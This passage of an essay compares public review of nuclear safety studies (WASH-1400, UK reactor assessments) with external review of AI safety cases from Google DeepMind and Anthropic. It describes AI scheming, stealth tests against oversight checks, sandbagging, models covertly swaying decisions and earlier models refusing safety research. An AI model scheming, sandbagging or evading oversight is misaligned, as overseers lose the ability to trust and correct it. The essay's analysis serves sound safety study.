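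Other reviewers were more willing to give numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, submitted a joint report on the draft. The Harvard Crimson described their report in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974). EPRI, the power industry's research institute, defended the final figures in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*.

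| Reviewer | Version | View of the study's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists and Sierra Club | Draft | Accident risk in the early 1980s over 400 times too low |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Final | Delayed cancers off by a factor of 4; shutdown failures in one type of reactor 10 times too low |
| Lewis's group | Final | Impossible to say whether too high or too low |
| EPRI | Final | Too low by a factor of less than 4 at worst, and probably too high |

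These reviewers were not all judging the same version or the same quantity, so the table somewhat exaggerates their disagreement. Their estimates still differed about as much as those of the teams that analysed one ammonia plant, and operating experience couldn't show who was right. The largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the arithmetic in the 50-trial example, that shows only that a reactor's chance of a core melt is probably below 1% a year, and the study's estimate was far lower than that.

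In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were. Lewis answered, "That's exactly right."

### Accidents that the study left out

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only pump still adding water was not designed for the job. They repaired the valves in time. Readers of WASH-1400 would not have learned that fire was an important cause of accidents.

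Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final version and estimated that the fire had a one in 300 chance of melting the core. The team treated the moment when the last four valves failed as random, but the valves failed because they ran on compressed air and the air ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same method would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

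The risk from earthquakes was harder to judge. The team thought that earthquakes added little to the overall risk, while two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used different assumptions and concluded that they might add a lot. Lewis's group found two errors in the team's calculation, one of which again involved the square root. But errors in a low estimate don't show that the true figure is high, and the group concluded that nobody had yet done an investigation good enough to settle the matter.

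The reviewers could name missing causes but couldn't tell whether their own list was complete. Some members of Lewis's group had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others thought overlooked accidents could raise the risk by a small factor at most, since several years of further study had revealed none that would double it. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could justify such confidence about a system as complicated as a nuclear plant.

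### Calculations that nobody could follow

As far as Lewis's group knew, every reviewer had trouble tracing how the study reached its conclusions. The document had no index, and readers had to go back and forth between the main text and the appendices for details that they never quite found. About thirty pages appeared twice, with no note saying so. Von Hippel had followed the study since the draft, but fourteen months after the final version came out, he told the NRC's advisory committee that he hadn't been able to review the study's new analysis adequately.

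Unlike the others, this complaint can be valid even if every number is correct. The problem it describes also made the other complaints harder to pursue, because reviewers can't show that a calculation is wrong if they can't find it, and the authors can't easily defend it.

Access helped some reviewers. The AEC's own regulatory staff were able to discuss the draft with the study's team, and the AEC sent their comments to Rasmussen in December 1974 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). Lewis's group had a year for its review, the NRC's cooperation and testimony from both sides. But few other organisations had the resources for a proper review, and many of the country's qualified experts worked for the reactor industry.

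The large number of comments didn't guarantee that somebody examined every important part of the study. Its results depended heavily on estimates of how often operators make mistakes, but few reviewers had discussed these, which surprised Lewis's group. The group had no specialist in operator error, so it asked several experts, who thought the estimates were well done but hadn't reviewed them in depth.

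The comments that arrived varied widely in quality. Lewis and colleagues complained that in debates about reactors, a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Good comments got lost among the rest, and some NRC staff became so defensive that they resisted good and bad comments alike. One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and told the group that 34 remained in the final version. The group quoted this tally without endorsing it, but agreed that the team's response to valid criticism had been too weak.

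### What the regulator changed

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public had read. Reviewers had often asked the team to relabel "fatalities" on the summary's charts as "early fatalities", because the charts left out later deaths from cancer, but the team had ignored the requests. The NRC also told its staff to send the group's report to everyone known to have received the study.

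But the NRC kept the method and wanted its staff to use it more. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or decide which accidents deserved the most attention, as long as they took the criticisms into account. This makes sense if the errors affect both sides of a comparison similarly. For example, if the estimates for two kinds of accident are both ten times too low, they still rank the accidents correctly.

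Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk, and Lewis's group had criticised the NRC for not acting on that. The group had also suspected that the study underrated how well operators would cope, though it admitted it had no numbers to support this. One accident can't show whether either judgment was right in general, or whether the study's probabilities were accurate.

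### Seventy comments in four years

Britain now routinely invites the public to comment on reactor designs. Regulators usually put a new type of reactor through a Generic Design Assessment (GDA) before a company can build it. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2025) explains that the company must publish information about the design on a website, invite comments and reply to them, and that the regulators see both the comments and the replies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA comments process* also requires the company to make the information accessible to people without technical training, for example through plain-English summaries.

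The comment process for the UK HPR1000, a design from a joint venture between the French company EDF and the Chinese company CGN, ran from November 2017 to September 2021. The vendor published draft safety, environmental and security reports and promised to answer relevant comments within 30 days, according to General Nuclear System's *Make a comment*. The process drew just over 70 responses, or fewer than two a month. *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, a press release from Bradwell B, the project that hoped to build the reactor, described this number as similar to those for earlier assessments.

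The comments covered subjects from the disposal of waste and spent fuel to climate change. Many people wanted to discuss things the process didn't cover, such as whether Britain should have nuclear power at all or whether Bradwell in Essex was a good place for a plant (General Nuclear System's *Common comment themes*). It is unclear whether any comment changed a technical finding.

We can't learn much about the design from so few responses. It seems more likely that hardly anyone read the safety report closely than that people read it carefully and found nothing wrong. A comment form doesn't give people a reason to examine a report or the expertise to do it. WASH-1400 attracted far more attention because it came out during a national argument about nuclear power, when several organisations had a reason to attack or defend it and experts who could do so.

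### Should safety cases be public?

Britain's offshore oil industry has been less open. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, the American offshore regulator came under pressure to adopt the British safety case, and *Lessons from the North Sea*, by the law professor Steinzor (2011), examined whether it should. An article in Hazards, a workplace safety magazine, about Steinzor's critique included the objection that British safety cases were "secret plans". On this view, the public should be able to read them and hold companies and regulators to account. Secrecy matters more when a regulator is short of staff, as the article said Britain's was, because there may be nobody else to notice a weak argument.

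Regulators have good reasons to withhold some material. The Office for Nuclear Regulation limits openness in design assessments to what the parties are free to publish, and refers to export controls on nuclear goods. A detailed account of a plant's weaknesses could also help a saboteur. These reasons justify removing certain pages but not withholding a whole safety case, and the British reactor assessments show that companies can publish a large part of one.

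WASH-1400 provides an example of a worse reason. It left out a long section on quality assurance, the checks that a plant's builders and inspectors carry out. The Union of Concerned Scientists raised this omission in 1977, along with internal memos by a team member named Gilbert. Gilbert described two possible approaches: the team could look only for evidence that the checks worked, or it could examine the deficiencies that inspectors had found. Gilbert recommended the second, but later told Lewis's group that leaving the section out had been the right decision, because opponents of nuclear power could have misused its facts in damaging ways, even though the facts were "indisputable".

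The study's team gave a different explanation, saying the section wasn't relevant to the task. Lewis's group rejected the charge of dishonesty but strongly disapproved of anyone having seriously considered the first approach. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the group's report. So even reviewers who had interviewed Gilbert and seen the memos disagreed about how to interpret them, and someone who had read only the published study couldn't have known there was anything to argue about.

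### Reactors and AI models

Some of this probably applies to AI safety cases. Reviewers could prove the square root and the strontium figure wrong because the study gave the numbers and the method, and the same would be true of a document about a language model. Reviewers also struggled with missing causes and untraceable calculations, and those difficulties didn't depend on nuclear physics either.

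But reactors are easier to assess than AI models in one important respect. Rasmussen's team had failure records for many of the parts and well-established physics to describe what happens when they fail, yet the reviewers still couldn't tell whether the team's estimate of the overall risk was too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of expert judgment by comparing it to betting on horses, where experienced people's odds match the results closely over time. They worried most about judgments on events that nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. An AI developer who estimates how often a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe has almost no experience to draw on either.

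## What could outsiders find in a published AI safety case?

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. With this argument, they tried to avoid having to estimate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe. In April 2026, six outsiders who had little more than the published material released a detailed review of the argument.

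### Two abilities and sixteen tests

The top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram is that a given model, used in a given setting, "could not cause severe harm" even if it were misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from its developers'. Phuong's team argued that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own situation) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The team then used test results to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, which would rule out severe harm if severe harm does require both.

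The safety case cites expert consensus for the claim that situational awareness is necessary. To argue that stealth is necessary, it compares AI systems to human employees. It reasons that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company or taking it over, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to do either.

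Google DeepMind wrote eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one situational awareness test, the model's configuration file limits it to short outputs, but its task requires a long one. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the file. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them.

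*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 tries at each test. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational awareness tests, so by the arithmetic of the 50-trial example, its true success rate on each of those eight is probably below 6%. Its best result on the other three was 42%. It did poorly on three of the five stealth tests, but succeeded about 44% of the time on another and 35% on the last. Google described at least the 35% as similar to human performance. The reviewers mostly disputed what these results imply about real use.

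### Four person-months of review

The review is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). Stephen Barrett, who had earlier led the attempt to quantify confidence in safety cases, also led this team. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The evaluation group METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

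Barrett's team used Assurance 2.0, which treats a safety case as complete only when no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. They then worked together to check the logic of each step, read the cited sources, brainstorm ways the model could cause harm, and weigh the test results.

They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. Showing this is easier than showing that the system is dangerous. The reviewers argued that Google DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model rather than about the company running it. They drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space, so readers can't fully check the review either.

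Some of the reviewers' complaints are that the case broke the conventions of Assurance 2.0, their preferred way of laying out arguments. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote the Assurance 2.0 manifesto. The guidance discourages arguing that a model lacks at least one of two abilities, for instance, though that argument is logically valid if severe harm requires both. The reviewers' more serious objection was that a model might cause severe harm with only one of them.

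### Flaws in the published text

The top claim is broader than the argument for it. Phuong's team mostly discussed severe harm through scheming, but the top claim doesn't mention scheming, so read literally it also covers accidents and misuse. The team wrote there that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but in the paper's abstract they wrote "almost certainly incapable". Anyone can confirm these mismatches by comparing the diagram with the text.

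It is less clear what to do about them. The reviewers understood Google DeepMind to have chosen the broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, adding "through scheming" would give up part of what Google DeepMind meant to claim, while keeping the broad claim would make the conclusion depend much more on oversight.

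Phuong's team also didn't define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had written that society should set the threshold. The reviewers replied that the company still had to say what its own claim covered. To continue their review, they adopted a definition based on a New York law and British government guidance. Under that definition, an incident is severe if it causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

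Next they read the sources for the expert consensus on situational awareness. One was a 2022 essay by Cotra about a model that deceives its developers by reasoning about how they train it. The reviewers agreed that this supports the claim that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but it doesn't establish how much. The other, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also discusses ways a model can go wrong without situational awareness, which Phuong's team left out. For the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, the diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting the claim.

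Readers could see from the task descriptions that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the model to notice that it must change a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up too easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

Google DeepMind had already published ten of the 20 defeaters on the review's main list. It had acknowledged, for example, that an AI may act too fast for its overseers to follow, and that the human scores used for comparison came from very few people. On these points, the reviewers objected mainly that the company had neither estimated how large the remaining risks were nor explained why they were acceptable. A developer that publishes its own doubts makes a reviewer's job easier, but doesn't settle whether those doubts are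 serious enough to change the conclusion.

### Counterexamples from public knowledge

The premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm was unusually easy to attack, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. The reviewers gave two main examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

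Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's outage passes it and refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. Both incidents were accidents, though. Unlike someone making an honest mistake, a saboteur has to hide the plan from colleagues who would intervene if they understood it. Google DeepMind could restate its premise as a claim about deliberate harm, which neither incident would directly contradict.

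The reviewers argued that one bad change, approved through ordinary channels, had been enough to do the damage. A misaligned model with access to those channels might submit such a change on purpose. The reviewers also briefly mentioned Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 through a trader's unauthorised bets. That is a better counterexample to the restated premise, because the trader acted deliberately. But he also worked hard to conceal the bets, so people could still argue about how much stealth severe harm requires.

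The team also looked for routes to severe harm that require neither ability. In one, an engineer gives an AI coding agent broad permissions on Google's systems. The agent makes a change that passes the automated checks, a colleague approves it without seeing the danger, and the change sets off a chain of failures in Google's cloud services. The agent needn't be hiding anything or know much about its situation. The reviewers rated this route moderately plausible without additional safeguards. Outsiders can see that the safety case doesn't address it, but not whether Google's checks would block it.

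### Questions that only Google could answer

Phuong's team wrote that their case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, a company of about 185,000 employees. They didn't specify who would use the model, for what work, or with which tools and permissions. They also didn't say who would check its output or how quickly anyone could shut it down.

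Google also didn't publish a full hazard analysis. It described three threats in prose, in which the model sabotages code, research or people's decisions, but gave no systematic account of their causes, likelihood and severity. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had a fuller, unreleased analysis.

They filled the gaps as well as they could by writing their own account of the hazards and modelling the deployed system as eleven components, including its memory, its tools, its safety monitors and the people who approve its work. They wrote that Google DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself. That is a little too harsh, because Google ran the tests with extra software that helped the model plan and reflect on its progress. But nobody outside Google could say how closely that software resembled what employees would use.

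The same problem limited the counter-case about oversight. The reviewers argued that an AI can produce more work than people can check, that overseers get tired and come to trust it, and that commercial pressure encourages companies to relax their controls. They also cited Google DeepMind's own finding that models in one stealth test swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. These are good reasons to ask how Google oversees its models, but the reviewers couldn't show that its oversight was weak because they didn't know what it consisted of.

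### Why they graded the evidence in words

Two of the reviewers examined how strongly the test results supported Google DeepMind's claims. For each claim, they asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and a higher ratio means stronger support.

They graded the support on a five-level scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks and doesn't reliably show the kind of situational awareness these tasks measure. They found only weak support for the claims that the safety case needs, which are about what the model can do in real use. A model that can't find a setting in a test might still learn about its situation gradually,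 from its instructions, stored memory or documents that employees give it.

The reviewers could have reported numbers, but decided that the inputs were too subjective. An invented example shows how much depends on them. Suppose two people agree that a model without situational awareness would fail a certain test 95% of the time. One thinks that a model with situational awareness would also fail it 60% of the time, because the test is awkward, and the other thinks 20%. Their likelihood ratios are

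0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 and 0.95 / 0.20 ≈ 4.8

If both people started out thinking the model was as likely to have situational awareness as to lack it, then after the model failed the test, the sceptic would be 61% confident that it lacked situational awareness and the other person would be 83% confident. Nobody could tell from the result which of them had judged the test correctly.

The overlap between tests matters even more. If a model fails nine independent tests, each with a ratio of 1.6, the ratios multiply to about 60, but if the tests all measure the same thing, the combined ratio could be as low as 1.6. Readers can see that Google DeepMind's nine configuration-file tests are similar, but they can't calculate exactly how similar. The two reviewers found it useful to think through the evidence this way, but they didn't find the resulting grades directly useful.

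The reviewers also worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might have a reason to fail it, so repeated failures could mean either that the model lacks situational awareness or that it has enough to fail on purpose. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility. The reviewers criticised the company for not ruling it out, but didn't say how anyone could prove that it hadn't happened.

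Even with honest failures, testing alone could not have met the reviewers' standard. They wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the arithmetic in the 50-trial example, supporting that figure would take about three billion trials without a failure. That standard comes from industries such as aviation, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should apply to a model that a company uses internally.

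### Would a crowd have found the same things?

The reviewers had doubts quickly, which is the best evidence that a crowd of readers could help check a safety case. When they compared notes from their first reading, they already had many of the points they would spend the following weeks developing. All of them could see that the case was incomplete, but no single reader had found everything, so pooling their notes helped. If Google DeepMind had been answering questions throughout, the team might have rejected the case almost immediately and asked for the missing information.

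But all six reviewers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds, and the team included specialists in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing. They had also studied the review method the week before. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted problems most readily. Some had never worked on a safety case before, so finding problems may not require years of practice with these documents. The review doesn't include the number of doubts each person found, so it's hard to say how much the less experienced reviewers added.

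Finding doubts also took less time than working out what they meant, which took up most of the four person-months. The team still ran out of time and never fully developed an early doubt about whether the case should consider how likely the model is to scheme, as well as whether it can. A crowd could divide up some of this work, such as checking citations, but deciding which doubts are valid would still be a problem.

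The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it meant the reviewers were not neutral judges of what they found. Nobody then decided between the two sides, and no second team reviewed the case independently to see whether it would raise the same objections.

### Whether the argument supported a real decision

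The reviewers couldn't establish what the safety case was for. They listed 14 possible purposes, including supporting a decision to deploy the model, encouraging further research and heading off regulation. Google had cited the case in its public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests, but the company's safety policy described its whole approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards appropriate to a deployment decision. If Phuong's team meant the case only as research, it is much less troubling that they published no full hazard analysis or plan for oversight.

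Google later relied on part of the argument. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) said outside testers had found that its next major model was substantially inclined to strategic deception in some limited circumstances. Google's experts judged this "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm" because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reasoning depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities, which the reviewers would soon dispute. Google still called the approach exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

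The test results soon changed too. Phuong's team had expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of tests on a model from February 2026, reported success rates of almost 100% on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. One was the test with the limit on output length. Google DeepMind judged that the model remained below the level that triggers closer investigation, because its results on other tests were inconsistent. The company had called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". If most of the tests measure the same ability, as the reviewers argued, near-perfect scores on three of them make it harder to say that the model lacks that ability.

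Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an update to its safety policy, came out the same month and addresses some of the same issues without mentioning the reviewers. It defines internal deployment as release to Google employees only, but this definition applies to Google's policy in general, so it doesn't show which employees the 2025 case referred to. The framework also commits the company to periodic assessments of misalignment risk once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness, and cites the paper by Phuong's team as a reference on safety cases.

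Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reused the objections in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which imagines a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case and the review, then withdrew the premise about oversight and revised the objections to it. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the review, so the paper shows that the objections can be applied in another setting, but not that anyone outside the original team accepts them.

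## How much of an AI risk report rests on evidence the public cannot see?

Barrett's team had to guess how Google supervises its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has been able to ask Anthropic such questions directly. It first did so for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions. METR has reviewed parts of several reports since. Comparing these reviews with the public reports is probably the best way to learn what ordinary readers miss, but the comparison has gaps because Anthropic could also remove material from METR's reviews.

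### Five redactions and two dozen questions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". A small team working on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) read the unredacted text and a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

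Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of the report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had minor objections to two of these labels, because one "intellectual property" passage was only commercially sensitive and the "public safety" passage also concerned Anthropic's own security. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But it judged that none of the five would have added much to the public's understanding of the risk, and the hidden text had little influence on METR's own conclusions.

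The private correspondence mattered more. Because of it, METR dropped three minor objections, which were about:

- why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models
- whether the model's written reasoning shows when it has decided to cheat
- how well it did on a test of misbehaving so rarely that testers would miss it (Anthropic had published only that it didn't trust the result, but told METR that the score was low)

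METR also downgraded a more serious objection, about an automated scan of the model's training tasks for anything that rewarded seeking power. It did so after learning privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. A member of the public could have raised all four objections but could not have learned that Anthropic had reasonable answers.

Anthropic also told METR that one experiment, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and that its published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes. METR also concluded from private details about training that Opus 4.6 differed too much from its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the older model's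 behaviour to be strong evidence about the newer one. Anthropic's check before publication led METR to change only this point, which it reworded to reveal less about the training.

Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, so the private exchange improved the public text.

METR's two main objections needed little private evidence. They were that Opus 4.6 may recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, and that Anthropic had given very little evidence of the limits of what the model can do. METR also noticed that the new report's list of load-bearing assumptions left out one that Anthropic had made in its 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anyone who read both reports could have spotted that. Public evidence also made METR more confident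 in accepting Anthropic's conclusion, because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Outsiders seem to miss more than details in Anthropic's argument about AI models doing research and development (R&D), even if details are all they miss in the sabotage report. AI could speed up AI research itself, and with it many other risks. In its February risk report, Anthropic called this risk very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating such research.

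Anthropic could mostly no longer use its tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 was as good as an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. On another, it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether, with better software and tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

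The original and updated versions of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contain nine objections between them. METR had the survey questions and some details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, so it is possible to work out whether a public reader could also have raised each objection.

| METR's objection | METR's rating | Could a public reader have raised it? |
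|---|---|---|
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Yes |
| No argument that AI research is a good early warning for other fields | Significant | Yes |
| People are bad at judging how AI affects their work | Significant | Yes, from published research |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Yes |
| Anthropic went back to five people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Yes, from the system card |
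| The lowest possible answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Partly |
| The survey's wording may have invited reassuring answers | Minor | No |
| The report left out the word "modest" | Minor | No |
| One person never directly answered | Significant | No |

The public could check only part of the objection about the lowest answer. Anthropic said that the question was about a probability of over 50%, so a careful reader could see that "none" left room for a lot of doubt. But only someone with the questionnaire could see that staff could not choose a lower figure. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought there was no chance at all. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

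To learn about the follow-up, a reader needed a different document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results and includes the first answers. As METR pointed out, three people had first said that the replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then messaged these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. Contacting only the five who gave worrying answers is also a problem because, if some people misread the question in each direction, it corrects the mistakes in only one. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think there was strong pressure, but a public reader had no way to know that.

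None of the survey's wording was public. Staff learned from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The question also covered only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Because the public couldn't see that word, staff seemed to have ruled out more than they had. A model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might still be able to after bigger ones.

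The missing answer was the clearest error, and nobody could have found it from the published documents. METR learned of it only because Anthropic was honest that one of the five people had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) said the published result counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. This factual mistake is easy to confirm with the records, much like the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's formula.

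Public readers did object to the survey as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that Anthropic could no longer rule out dangerous research abilities with its tests and had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey. He wrote this before Anthropic released the sabotage report and had only the system card. He could see that the survey was weak evidence without knowing how many people had changed their answers.

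METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic's private information also helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

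The public had only short summaries of the questionnaire, the answers, the internal research tasks and the data on the pace of progress. Counting redactions would have badly understated how much of this argument was hidden, because Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in this case.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of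 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may well have been true, and it matched Anthropic's best guess. But it would have been just as true if the factor had been 1.2, and a reader could not tell 1.2 from 1.97.

The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI plausibly explains the increase. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

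Cotra works at METR but hadn't worked on its assessment or seen the unredacted version. From the public text, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Since the rule covers expectations as well as observations, people with the same data could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July.

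### What METR could read but not publish

METR published a separate study of the speed-up on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

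Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

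Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work, but defended the redactions because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. The concern about speeding up rivals is serious, because faster AI research is the danger METR was investigating. But a company would also want to withhold these details for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

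Readers could still examine the published part of the argument, which was mainly about an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The 1.9 estimate also depends on scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. METR admitted that all this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

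Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. If Anthropic had released the data, more people could have proposed and criticised interpretations, and someone might have found a plain mistake. But they would probably still have reached different estimates, like the teams that analysed the red cards or the ammonia plant.

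The law mostly allows redactions of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act also permits redactions, for reasons including trade secrets and public safety. In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI send a full report to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, without sensitive commercial information. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting METR's assessment at all, but suggested that Congress demand the full version.

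### Who controls the review

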